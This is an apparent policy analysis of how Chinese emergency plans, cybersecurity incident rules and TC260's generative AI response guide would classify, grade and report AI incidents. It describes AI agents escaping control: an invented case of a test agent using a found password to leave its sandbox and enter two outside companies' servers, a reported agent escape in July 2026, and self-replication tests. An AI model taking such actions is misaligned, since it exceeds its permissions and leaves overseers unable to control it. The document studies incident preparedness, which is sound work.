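Some commentators have drawn strong conclusions from the 2025 plan. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary on an Australian think tank's website, claims that the plan listed AI security "alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster". AI Safety in China's *China is taking AI safety seriously*, an op-ed by Concordia AI, claims only that the plan "lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks", without specifying what kind of list.

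Section 3.2.1 of the plan tells local authorities and departments to improve their monitoring networks and strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of subjects ending with "network data security, artificial intelligence security, etc." (网络数据安全、人工智能安全等). It also tells them to share what they learn, look for early signs of anything that could cause a public emergency, and suggest warnings and countermeasures. The list includes traffic conditions and the movement of people, which officials monitor because they can lead to disasters, even though they are not disasters themselves.

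The plan classifies emergencies in section 1.3, which does not list AI. The closest entries are cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, which the plan counts as accidents. The Strategist's claim is therefore wrong as stated.

Zhang and colleagues come closer with their list for "mass monitoring and prevention". But in the Chinese phrase, *qunce qunfang* (群测群防), "mass" refers to the ordinary people who help professionals look out for danger, such as villagers who watch a slope for signs of a landslide. It does not refer to the number of possible victims. Zhang and colleagues also write of AI security "incidents", a word the plan does not use here.

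Still, the drafters evidently thought AI problems could lead to public emergencies, or they would have had no reason to call for monitoring them. Three days after state media published the plan, the Politburo held a study session on public safety. According to AI Safety in China, the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. State media printed only what they called the plan's "main contents", so the full text may contain more. On the published evidence, Beijing has told officials to monitor AI for signs of trouble but has not made it a category of disaster.

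### Which class would an AI catastrophe fall into?

An event's class affects which powers officials have and what they can demand of a company. The table compares the three classes that could plausibly apply.

| | Accident | Public health incident | Public security incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event that could fit | An agent escapes and disables outside networks | An outbreak of a pathogen made with AI help | The deliberate release of that pathogen |
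| Colour-coded warnings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main powers | Stop the use of equipment; suspend harmful business activity | The same, unless infectious disease law provides otherwise | Control buildings, equipment and electricity in a specified area |
| First duties of the organisation involved | Contain the danger, rescue people, report | The same | Report; send a senior person to calm the situation |

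A loss-of-control event that took the form of a network intrusion would most likely count as an accident, and the plan makes the CAC's Party counterpart responsible for coordinating the response to cybersecurity incidents. A commentary in The Strategist objects to treating AI crises as cybersecurity incidents. It argues that when a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour and not from a compromised system. The commentary is about Australia, but its argument also applies to China. The argument is weaker for cases like the OpenAI escape of July 2026, in which the agents compromised someone else's systems. It would be stronger if a model spread to servers it had rented, since no one would have broken into anything.

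The class could also change during the emergency. If an escaped system began to manipulate share prices, the event would start to look like a public security incident, because the plan puts financial incidents in that class. If someone had released the system on purpose, the police would have a criminal case from the start.

An AI-enabled biological attack would probably fall into two classes. Doctors would first see patients with an unexplained disease, which is a public health incident. Once investigators suspected an attack, the event would also become a public security incident, as a terrorism or criminal case. According to the plan, classes often overlap, and officials should analyse such events case by case and coordinate their response. This would probably work well enough for treating patients and finding the attacker.

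The AI developer's position would be much less clear. The duty to contain the danger falls on the organisation where an accident or outbreak occurs, and the developer may be far away. A company whose own problems led to a public security incident must report it and quickly send a senior person to the scene to mediate. That rule suits a strike at a factory, but it does little to stop a chatbot from giving the same instructions to a second attacker. Officials could still demand the attacker's chat records under Article 83, but only after they had realised that AI was involved, and neither the law nor the plan requires them to check.

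The severity level would be uncertain too, because neither text has a threshold written for AI. The plan reduces this problem by requiring local authorities to report immediately any event that could become serious or especially serious, regardless of the grading standards. It also requires them to raise the response level "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary. An unprecedented AI accident would fit that description, but someone would have to recognise it early enough.

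### No special plan for AI

By October 2026 no Chinese authority at national, provincial or ministerial level appears to have published an emergency plan devoted to AI, though an unpublished one may exist. Provinces may not need to wait for Beijing to write one, since Gansu province's rules of July 2025 provide for adding special plans when needed. Chongqing's five-year plan for AI development, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), sets only a general goal of having a largely complete system of AI safety governance by 2030.

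The closest ministerial text is an emergency plan for data security incidents in the industry and information technology sector, which the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2024) describes. Companies that process data must grade an incident as soon as they discover it, and must warn the local regulator if they think a "relatively large" or more serious incident may occur. The plan would be useful if someone stole a developer's training data, and perhaps if they stole the model itself, but of little use if a customer got the model to help design a pathogen, because no data would have leaked. The national cybersecurity incident plan could also be used if an AI emergency spread through networks.

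The Response Guide deals specifically with generative AI, but it is advice from a standards committee. AI Safety in China says the guide lays procedural and institutional foundations but "only briefly references frontier risks". The Strategist counts the national guidelines as part of what it calls the world's only national-level plan for an AI crisis. That description overstates the significance of a single entry in a monitoring list and a voluntary guide.

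Chinese leaders could make up for some of this by improvising in a crisis. The overall plan allows the Party leadership and the State Council to create a new national command for an emergency that existing bodies cannot handle. This command could bring together the police, health officials, network specialists and AI companies. Its members would still have to settle, during the emergency, who could order a model offline and which companies had to comply.

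## What could the cybersecurity incident plan contribute?

If an AI system attacked computer networks, Chinese officials would already have a chain of command. The National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan is a special plan that sets out who leads when networks fail or come under attack. Central officials circulated it to governments at all levels in January 2017 and the CAC published it that June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a notice from the American technology trade association USITO. Officials wrote the plan to meet a requirement in the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law, which CSET (2025) translated, still has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

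The CAC does not appear to have published a revised cybersecurity plan by October 2026, though one may be coming. Shanghai's emergency management bureau told city departments in 2026 that a new national round of plan revisions had begun, and asked them to reassess every special plan more than two years old. The notice does not mention the cybersecurity plan, but a revision would give the CAC a chance to add AI.

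### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

The plan covers harm to networks, information systems and their data, whether caused by an attack, human error, a technical fault or a natural disaster. Local governments and public bodies have copied its structure closely. Cangxi county in Sichuan province counts harmful content as a type of incident but leaves the response to a separate plan, and Northwest A&F University did much the same in March 2026. So most of this system deals with broken or compromised machines rather than content, which is the usual focus of Chinese AI regulation.

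There are four levels of incident. The table gives the criteria for damage to important systems and the personal data thresholds that have applied since November 2025, as described by the Chinese law firm 汉坤 (2026).

| Level | Damage to important systems | People whose data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | Widespread paralysis; systems cannot do their work | At least 100 million |
| Serious | Long interruption or partial paralysis | At least 10 million |
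| Relatively serious | Interruption that clearly reduces performance | At least 1 million |
| Common | Lesser harm | Fewer than 1 million |

An incident can also reach the upper levels if someone steals or alters state secrets or important data and this threatens national security or social stability. What appears to be a 2023 draft of the official grading guide sets more thresholds for the top level, including a complete failure of critical infrastructure for six hours, disruption to water, power or transport for 10 million people, and direct losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million). An incident also qualifies if attackers alter a major website to show illegal material that gets a million views.

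The levels depend partly on who is using them. 重庆市地方金融监督管理局, the local financial regulator in Chongqing, adapted the national criteria so that a shutdown of its own important systems could count as especially serious. This is sensible for an office planning its own response, but two organisations may then use the same label for events of very different size. AI developers that wrote their own plans would have the same problem unless regulators gave them a common scale.

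### From a warning to a review

The Party's central cyberspace office, which shares its staff with the CAC, heads the response structure. Provincial and municipal cyberspace offices coordinate the response below it. In Shanghai, for example, the municipal office organises work across departments and appoints an expert group to advise it (Shanghai Municipality, 2019). Ministries have plans for their own fields. The industry ministry's November 2017 plan for public networks created an emergency office led jointly by the ministry and the CAC (CMS Law-Now, *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, 2017). The operator of a damaged system is responsible for the initial response.

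Before an incident, officials can issue warnings on the usual scale from blue to red, according to Reuters (2017). After an incident, the response depends on its level. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) describes four response levels that match the warnings. At the highest level, officials set up an emergency headquarters, monitor the situation around the clock and coordinate several departments, according to OpenGov Asia. Organisations that conceal an incident face penalties.

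A draft Beijing guide from 2025, which cites the national plan as a basis, explains how this would work inside a city government department. The city's cybersecurity authorities take charge of incidents at the top three levels, and the department helps on site. The department handles less serious incidents itself, under a group chaired by its director, whose members must be reachable 24 hours a day. If the department cannot contain an incident with its own people and equipment, it must raise the response level.

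The guide uses a defaced website as its worked example. The person on duty disconnects the server, or arranges for the cloud provider to isolate it, and reports the incident. Technicians preserve the logs and work out from them how the attacker got in. They then remove malicious code, change the passwords, restore the page and watch for another attack. The response can end only after the system is working normally, the team has removed any secondary harm and the remaining risks are under control. The department has 20 days to submit a review of how well the plan worked.

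### What CNCERT does

CNCERT does much of the technical work that officials rely on to decide whether an incident is spreading. During the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment, CNCERT counted attacks across the Chinese internet. Yan Hanbing, deputy head of its operations department, told state television that it had detected more than a million attacks and nearly 10,000 infected machines by noon on 13 May. A day later, CNCERT put the number of infected machines at about 35,000. A similar count would be very useful to an AI emergency team if copies of an agent were spreading.

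CNCERT also collects and shares network security information. Under industry ministry rules from 2009, telecoms operators, domain name registries and other bodies submit this information, and the ministry entrusts CNCERT with analysing and publishing it. The ministry's 2017 measures on internet threats cover malicious addresses, malicious programs and security weaknesses that have harmed the public or could do so. CNCERT's role therefore extends beyond cleaning up after attacks. It can give technical help during an incident, and it has long belonged to FIRST and APCERT, the global and Asia-Pacific associations through which national response teams contact each other. Reuters reported that the 2017 plan also requires the relevant departments to open international channels when a sudden threat crosses borders.

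The incident reporting measures in force since 1 November 2025 have given CNCERT another role. The CAC runs a national reporting service (12387), and its notice on the measures directs people to a website and email address that CNCERT hosts. Operators must report incidents at the top three levels. If critical infrastructure is involved, they must tell the police and the department that protects it within one hour. Central government bodies must tell their own cyberspace office within two hours, and most other operators must tell the provincial one within four. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause may send basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, and must submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident, according to China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Regulators may reduce or waive penalties for operators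 that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

### What AI planners could copy

The round-the-clock contact point would be the easiest part to copy, and AI incident reporting needs one. Anyone in China can call 12387 to report a network incident, but the Framework's advice on reporting AI incidents names no agency to call. The same service could take AI reports if its staff asked a few extra questions, such as which version of a model was involved, what permissions it had, and whether anyone outside the company held a copy. The staged deadlines would also suit AI incidents, because a developer might know within an hour that an agent had left its test environment but need weeks to find out why.

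Graded warnings would be useful too, but officials would need to tie each colour to something recipients should do, because a colour alone would mostly worry people. If a new model could find software flaws much faster than earlier ones, officials might use a yellow warning to tell banks and hospitals to bring forward their security updates. They might use a red warning to tell cloud companies to look for a particular agent and cut it off.

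Drills transfer well to AI because shutting down a widely used model is difficult. A developer may have to cancel an agent's credentials, stop copies running in several data centres and move hospitals or other important customers to another system without interrupting their work. A company that has practised these steps is less likely to hesitate in a real emergency. Under the Beijing guide, departments are to revise their plans after drills and real incidents, and to review or revise them at least once a year. AI developers would probably need to do so more often, since a new model may behave differently from the one in the last drill.

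The guide also recommends choosing qualified companies in advance as technical support teams. For AI, these teams would need people who can read an agent's activity logs, reproduce a way around a model's safeguards and judge whether an agent acted on a user's orders or against them. Many of those people work for AI developers, so regulators would have to decide whether one company's engineers may examine a rival's model, and on what terms.

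The industry ministry has already extended the cybersecurity template to a new field. Its trial plan for data security incidents uses the same four levels, with a new definition based on harm from altered, leaked or misused data. An AI plan could also keep the structure, but replacing the definition would be harder than it was for data security.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials grade a cyber incident by what has happened to systems and data, but an AI model can have a dangerous capability while every system works normally. If a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen, the company would have no cyber incident to report, just as it would have no data leak to report under the industry ministry's plan. The same would be true if the company discovered in testing that an unreleased model could give such help. Even after many people had fallen ill, the 2017 plan would still be of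 little use, because the harm would be to people rather than networks.

The plan fits an escaped agent much better, but not completely. If an agent broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim could report an ordinary cyberattack. The four-hour deadline would apply only if the damage reached the third level, which it might not if the agent broke into one company and took little. The reporting measures are less clear about whether the developer would have to report, since its own systems might be undamaged. If the agent had escaped but not yet harmed anyone, the measures would probably not apply. The Emergency Response Law's wider duty to report abnormal situations might still apply if officials thought serious social harm was possible.

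The ministry's 2017 threat measures come closer to what an AI emergency plan requires, since they allow for action before harm occurs. But they concern threats that exist or spread on the public internet, and a model on a developer's private servers has not yet reached it. CNCERT could not find such a model by watching network traffic, so it would depend on the developer to disclose test results.

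Open-weight models cause a different problem, because someone who has downloaded a model to help plan an attack has every reason not to install a fix. Cybersecurity teams are used to late patches. WannaCry spread so far partly because many computers on internal networks lacked the available updates, as Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy explained in the same broadcast. But the owners of those computers were the victims, so they had a strong incentive to install the updates once they understood the danger. Public warnings are also riskier for models. A warning about a software flaw may help people protect themselves, but a warning about a dangerous model could also tell attackers which one to download.

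Officials could ask Chinese hosting platforms to remove an open model and cloud companies to refuse to run it, which would slow down some users. But private copies would remain, so the remaining risks might never be under control, which the Beijing guide requires before a response can end. An AI plan would therefore need a way to move from emergency work to long-term protection, such as better disease surveillance or stronger defences for the systems the model could attack.

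### Could CNCERT take on AI?

CNCERT could plausibly run the reporting and emergency mechanisms that the Framework did not assign to a specific body. It already receives incident reports, has warned thousands of organisations and helped to develop the Framework's second edition. Giving it the job would be quicker than creating a new body, and would avoid having companies report an AI agent's attack to one office as a cyber incident and to another as an AI incident.

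The main argument against this is that CNCERT's experience is in networks. It would be well equipped to trace an agent scanning computers across the country, but much less equipped to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was dangerous. Its staff might also treat loss of control as another kind of intrusion and look for an outside attacker when the problem was the model itself. A new AI response team could hire the right specialists from the start, but it would take years to build the contacts and trust that CNCERT has, and it might become one more agency competing for control in a crisis.

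Dividing the work seems more practical than either choice alone. CNCERT could run the contact point, send out warnings and handle the network side of an incident, while AI evaluators and biosecurity experts, permanently on call, assessed the model. This would work best when AI agents attack networks, because such attacks are already reported under existing rules. The experts could not assess dangerous capabilities found in testing until regulators required developers to report them.

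## How would an AI incident be classified and graded?

A company that discovers an AI incident has to decide what kind of incident it is (classification, 分类) and how serious it is (grading, 分级). These decisions determine which response plan the company follows and how fast it must call a regulator. TC260's Response Guide sets out both steps for generative AI, using a cybersecurity standard as its base.

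### The standard behind the Response Guide

*GB/T 20986-2023* (2023) is a recommended national standard for classifying and grading cybersecurity incidents. An earlier version, GB/Z 20986-2007, was only a guidance document. The 2023 standard has ten categories:

- malicious programs
- network attacks
- data security
- information content
- equipment failures
- improper operation
- latent security hazards
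- abnormal behaviour
- force majeure
- other incidents

Most of these categories describe something that goes wrong in a network or happens to it. The latent hazards category is wider because it includes weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

TC260 had settled on the Response Guide's basic grading method before Xi called for AI emergency response in April 2025, though AI Safety in China links the guide to that call. TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a draft on 18 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). That draft already had the same four levels and three measures of severity as the final version. The final version is dated 15 September 2025 in China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and TC260 released it a week later.

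Accounts of the guide differ on how many incident categories it has. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten, as do Zhang and colleagues, while AI Safety in China describes three. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), TC260 follows the standard's method, which considers causes, threats, attack methods and harm, and the resulting categories are content, data and cyberattack incidents "among others". TC260 therefore probably adopted all ten categories and concentrated on the three that matter most to a chatbot company.

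| Main type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content security | Illegal or harmful output, as national AI standards define it, including advice on cyberattacks, hacking or data theft |
| Data security | Leaked or altered data, and "poisoned" data that someone has planted to corrupt a model |
| Cyberattack | Attacks on the AI service, such as tampering with the model or flooding the service with traffic |

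TC260 put hacking advice under content security, so a chatbot that explains how to hack a bank is in the same category as one that spreads a political rumour. Grouping them together makes some sense because in both cases the company has to stop the model from giving a certain answer. The grouping is less helpful when an AI agent carries out the hack.

### Three measures of severity and four levels

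Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. The four levels have the same names as those in the 2017 cybersecurity plan. The table combines the examples in AI Safety in China with the reporting rules in Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025).

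| Level | Example | Report to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1, especially serious | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | Immediate |
| 2, serious | A mass leak of sensitive personal data | Immediate |
| 3, relatively serious | Less serious than level 2 | Immediate |
| 4, common | Lesser incidents | Routine |

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* adds conditions, calling for an immediate report of an incident at level 3 or above if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad social effect. Its examples are large data leaks and output that seriously violates core socialist values. The last condition is broad enough to cover almost any incident at these levels, so the two accounts differ little in practice.

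The numerical triggers suit content security because a company can count how often its chatbot gave a forbidden answer and how many people saw it. The threshold of 10,000 users is low for a popular Chinese service. But the triggers work poorly for an event that happens once, out of public view.

### What a provider should do in each phase

The guide's four phases are preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. It addresses companies and the government departments that handle incidents, but gives companies most of the work.

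During preparation, a company writes a response strategy and separate measures for each category and level of incident. It appoints and trains an incident response team, holds drills, and decides when staff should refer a problem to someone more senior. According to LexisNexis, TC260 refers companies to an older standard on security incidents, GB/T 20985.1-2017, for the management side of preparation. The technical preparation is more specific to generative AI and includes a database of known risks, keyword lists, and a regularly updated library of tests.

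The company monitors user inputs, the model's outputs and parameters, and the traffic on its own systems. Staff get automatic alerts when something looks wrong. For instance, a sudden change in the parameters might mean someone has tampered with the model.

Once an incident begins, the team classifies and grades it, activates the matching plan, reports to regulators where necessary, and investigates the cause. It can contain the problem by suspending the service or retraining the model, and it tests the service after restoring it. Afterwards the company audits its response, records the lessons, and updates its manuals and training.

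### A chatbot invents a dam failure

Two invented cases show how this works. In the first, a moderate earthquake strikes a western province at night. A popular chatbot with a search function finds an old notice about an evacuation drill and falsely tells users that a dam has burst. Within two hours, 3 million people have seen the answer and users have forwarded screenshots of it 150,000 times. Cars leaving the valley block the road that ambulances need.

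The company would classify this as a content security incident because its service is spreading false information. If it later found that someone had planted the notice to mislead the chatbot, the case would also involve data poisoning. The team could not know this in the first hour, but it could start with the content plan and add to it later.

The service is important because so many people use it. The company's losses are small, but the harm to society is considerable. The incident's grade is therefore at least level 3 and probably higher, and it would reach level 1 if officials thought the panic threatened national security.

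The general cybersecurity thresholds do not settle how the incident would be graded. The dam story passes two alternative thresholds in the 2023 draft of the national grading guide, one million views and 100,000 reposts on social platforms. However, these apply to websites and platforms that someone has attacked and altered, and nobody attacked the chatbot. Officials could instead use a separate criterion in the draft, which covers events that disrupt the work and lives of at least 30% of a province's people.

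The company should report the incident to the regulator immediately, without waiting to settle its exact level, because it affects more than 10,000 people and is at least level 3. If the event also counts as a network security incident under the 2025 reporting measures, the company has at most four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace office.

**Containment and recovery.** The company could block questions about the dam, switch off the search function or suspend the whole service. It could not remove screenshots from other companies' platforms, which is a good reason to tell officials quickly so they can publish a correction. Before restoring the search function, the company would test the chatbot with questions about earthquakes and dams, then add those questions to its test library.

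The guide works well in this case because the harm is visible and easy to count, the company controls the source, and a grade that was off by one level would make little difference in the first few hours.

### An agent leaves its test environment

In the second case, a developer tests an unreleased agent over a weekend. The agent's task is to repair a program inside a sandbox. It finds an engineer's password in a log file, uses it to get out of the sandbox, and signs in to servers at two other companies to look for a working copy of the program. It reads some files on those servers but changes nothing there, then completes the repair. An engineer notices the outside connections on Monday.

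**Does the guide apply?** TC260 wrote the guide to implement the Interim Measures on generative AI services, and this agent has no users. Chinese AI regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research, according to a *Science* article by the lead drafters of two academic proposals for an AI law and their co-authors, as summarised by AI Safety in China. The developer could therefore reasonably conclude that the guide doesn't cover its test. The remaining steps assume that the developer follows the guide anyway.

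None of the three main incident types fits this case well. It is not a content incident, because the agent gave nobody hacking advice. The data category is possible, because the agent read other companies' files without permission, but it would describe only the result. The cyberattack category seems more natural, but its examples are attacks on an AI service, and here the AI was the intruder.

Two of the ten items on the full list, "abnormal behaviour" and "improper operation", might cover a model that exceeded its instructions, but a regulator could not tell from either term that this had happened. "Abnormal behaviour" could equally describe an unexplained rise in network traffic, and "improper operation" an employee's misuse of a password.

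When grading the incident, the developer would probably judge the importance of its own test system, which serves no customers. The developer has lost no business, and nobody outside has noticed any harm. That points to level 4, the same level as a minor fault in a chatbot. If one of the outside companies ran a hospital's records system, the affected data would be more important, but the business loss and social harm would still be close to zero.

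At level 4 the developer would file a routine report. Even if the numerical triggers applied at this level, the incident wouldn't meet them, since there were two intrusions and no affected users. Regulators might learn of the escape too late to warn other developers running similar tests.

Other rules would not reliably fill the gap. The industry ministry's trial plan for data security incidents covers only those that cause actual harm, so it probably would not apply if an agent read files without consequence. The Emergency Response Law's wider reporting duty would help only if the developer recognised that the escape might lead to a public emergency.

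**Containment.** The developer should cancel the password, look for copies of the agent, warn the two companies and keep the original model for investigators. There is no service to suspend, and retraining the model straight away could be a mistake, because the new version might behave better in tests without anyone having learned why the old one broke out.

This grade is too low because it depends on luck. If the agent had deleted the hospital's records while looking for the program, the incident could have reached one of the upper levels, even though the model and the failure of control would have been the same. A regulator trying to prevent the next accident would need to hear about the incident in either case.

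Grading by damage is defensible because emergency levels help officials decide where to send people and equipment, and an escape that hurt nobody may need neither. If every minor sandbox breach brought a high-level response, officials would waste time and companies might hide their problems. But a regulator can require a fast report without starting a large emergency operation. TC260's method uses the same level to set both the scale of the response and the speed of reporting, so an incident with little damage also gets a slow report.

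### Is it a content control standard?

Zhang and colleagues call the guide China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, headlined its notice *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), but wrote in the notice that the guide covers a range of risks, including cyberattacks. Concordia AI regards the guide as a foundation, but its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and not at all to loss of control.

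The readings differ most on cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues list "AI-generated cyberattacks" among the incidents that the guide covers. If this includes attacks that an agent carries out by itself, the escaped agent does fit a category. AI Safety in China gives a more detailed account, in which the guide refers to an AI that shares attack techniques with a user, and its cyberattack category covers attacks on the AI service. That account seems more likely to be right, and it would mean that TC260 did not plan for an AI that carries out cyberattacks itself.

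Much in the guide supports Trivium China's headline. Its example for the highest level is misinformation, its reporting rules mention core socialist values, and it expects companies to prepare keyword lists. But "content control" is too narrow a description, because the guide also covers data leaks and tampering with models. The phrase better describes the incidents for which the guide gives the clearest instructions.

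Some parts of the guide provide a better foundation for frontier risks than others. A response team that has practised reaching the right people at night and an established contact with a regulator would be useful in almost any emergency. The monitoring system would be harder to adapt, because staff who watch users' questions and a chatbot's answers would miss an agent that opened a connection during an internal test, unless the company extended the same monitoring to its laboratories.

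Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the playbook is enough. They compare preparedness to fire safety and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. By that comparison, most of the guide's response phase is a fire escape, because it would help a company limit the damage only after something had gone wrong.

### How to count near misses and dangerous capabilities

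The most precise definition of a near miss comes from the United States. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

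The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this, but where the risk of a full incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident mainly in that the AI is the source of the problem rather than its target. It also calls the agencies' document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents, but this overlooks China's May 2026 policy on agents.

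Under these definitions, the weekend escape is a control incident, whether or not anyone lost money. If the engineer's password had failed and the agent had stayed in the sandbox, the attempt would probably have been a near miss. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also recommend preserving the model's weights and test environment to the extent investigators need them. Following that recommendation would have prevented the hasty retraining.

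TC260 could add a similar category to its guide, but it would have to keep the existing one for cyberattacks. The American definition excludes an agent that a hacker has hijacked, because the agencies treat the hacker's commands as instructions. In the first hours, a developer often won't know whether an agent acted on its own or followed instructions hidden in a web page. A sensible Chinese rule would require a report in either case and let investigators choose the category later.

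A new category wouldn't solve the grading problem unless TC260 also changed how it measures severity. The American agencies recommend severity scoring for control incidents. American state law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zhang and colleagues compare with Chinese rules, offer other approaches. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so the duty can begin before anyone is hurt. The European code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matters for near misses because a company can easily keep them to itself.

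California's test would still miss the weekend escape, because reading a few files puts nobody in immediate physical danger. A better scale would also measure how far the agent got. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have developed a similar scale for tests of self-replication, according to AI Safety in China. They divide the process into four stages, in which a model recognises that its situation calls for action, forms an intention to copy itself, makes the copy, and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The researchers designed the stages for evaluations, but a regulator could use them to rank real incidents, with a working copy outside the company near the top.

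Dangerous capabilities are harder for an incident guide to cover. A developer that finds one in testing has no incident to report, as under the cybersecurity plan, and the finding would score near zero on all three of TC260's measures. Chinese companies probably already have this kind of information, since DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without publishing the results.

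Zhang and colleagues would handle dangerous abilities through thresholds that developers set before testing. TC260's Framework grades AI systems partly by their level of intelligence, and TC260 could use a similar measure for incidents. The cybersecurity standard already has a category of latent hazards for recording and grading unexploited weaknesses. TC260 could extend that category to dangerous abilities, although a software flaw can usually be repaired and there may be no such fix for a model's knowledge of virology.

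China is also helping to write an international guideline on managing security incidents in generative AI services. In August 2026 its industry ministry, two Chinese companies and a South Korean university submitted a revised draft, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards. Like the title of TC260's guide, the draft refers to services. If the final guideline covers only services, countries that adopt it will need separate rules for incidents that models cause before release.

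## What would trigger action before harm occurs?

To act before an AI system causes harm, a regulator needs a trigger other than the harm itself. That trigger could be a model's capabilities, which testers can measure before release, or its behaviour, such as an agent trying to use a password that nobody gave it. Chinese authorities have written more about behaviour, mainly in documents on AI agents. Most of the detailed proposals on capability come from a state-backed laboratory, an industry alliance and a group of scholars, none of which can compel companies to follow the proposals.

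| Text | Legal force | Trigger | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's draft AI safety standards system, January 2025 | None; a plan for future standards | None yet | New standards, some of them on loss of control |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidance | An agent breaks its rules or exceeds its permissions | Intervention and blocking; recalls in sensitive sectors |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once issued; in drafting | No public text | No public text |
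| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Voluntary | Test results near a yellow line or over a red line | More safeguards, or limits on development and release |
| Industry commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary | Risks that a company finds in its own tests | "Timely" remedies, which the company chooses |
| Required frontier safety policies, 2026 | Academic proposal | A model reaches a dangerous capability threshold | Safeguards that the developer chose in advance |

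### Standards that TC260 has only planned

In January 2025 TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System, which lists the standards it wants for implementing the first edition of the Framework. It took comments until 21 February, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards work. The draft is a planning document and imposes no obligations on companies. Any binding requirements would have to come from the individual standards, nearly all of which are voluntary.

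AI Safety in China counts 24 current and future standards in the draft. SESEC's figures add up to the same total, with 16 documents that TC260 had published and eight more that it was working on, only one of them mandatory. Some of this work dealt with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 had only announced plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment and agents. For example, it proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear at the time whether anyone was writing it.

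TC260 has raised frontier risks before without creating tests for them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a February 2024 draft of its basic requirements for generative AI told providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks in the standard that TC260 completed in 2025 is of this kind. The standards list shows that the committee is planning for loss of control, but gives little indication of when developers will have to test for it.

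The industry ministry's own committee on AI standards has proposed a more specific timeline. In March 2025 it published a draft plan for standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and the safe use of agents. It aimed to finish them in two to three years, which would mean 2027 or 2028.

### Agents that exceed their authority

The May 2026 policy on AI agents is more useful as a trigger because it identifies behaviour that should prompt intervention. The CAC and two ministries issued it as "implementation opinions", which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls guidelines. Such documents mainly set tasks for government departments. They rank below department rules, so a regulator would have to rely on another law to punish a company.

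The wording is also softer than some news reports suggest. The Standard reported that the rules "require developers" to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The Chinese text, which Sinocism published with a translation, mentions this ability in a paragraph on software tools, as something new tools should improve. The sentence does not mention developers or set a minimum standard.

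According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), the ministries list data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering, system vulnerabilities and loss of operational control as risks. They respond mainly with research, including on security tests and a possible evaluation system for agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed the risk of losing control, in the practical sense, to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

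The policy's clearest trigger is the limit of an agent's authority. The ministries want companies to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions that the agent may make alone. A company could build these limits into its software. For instance, a purchasing agent might be allowed to compare prices on its own, required to ask before paying, and barred from changing a supplier's bank details. If it tried to change them, the software could block the attempt and alert a person before any money moved.

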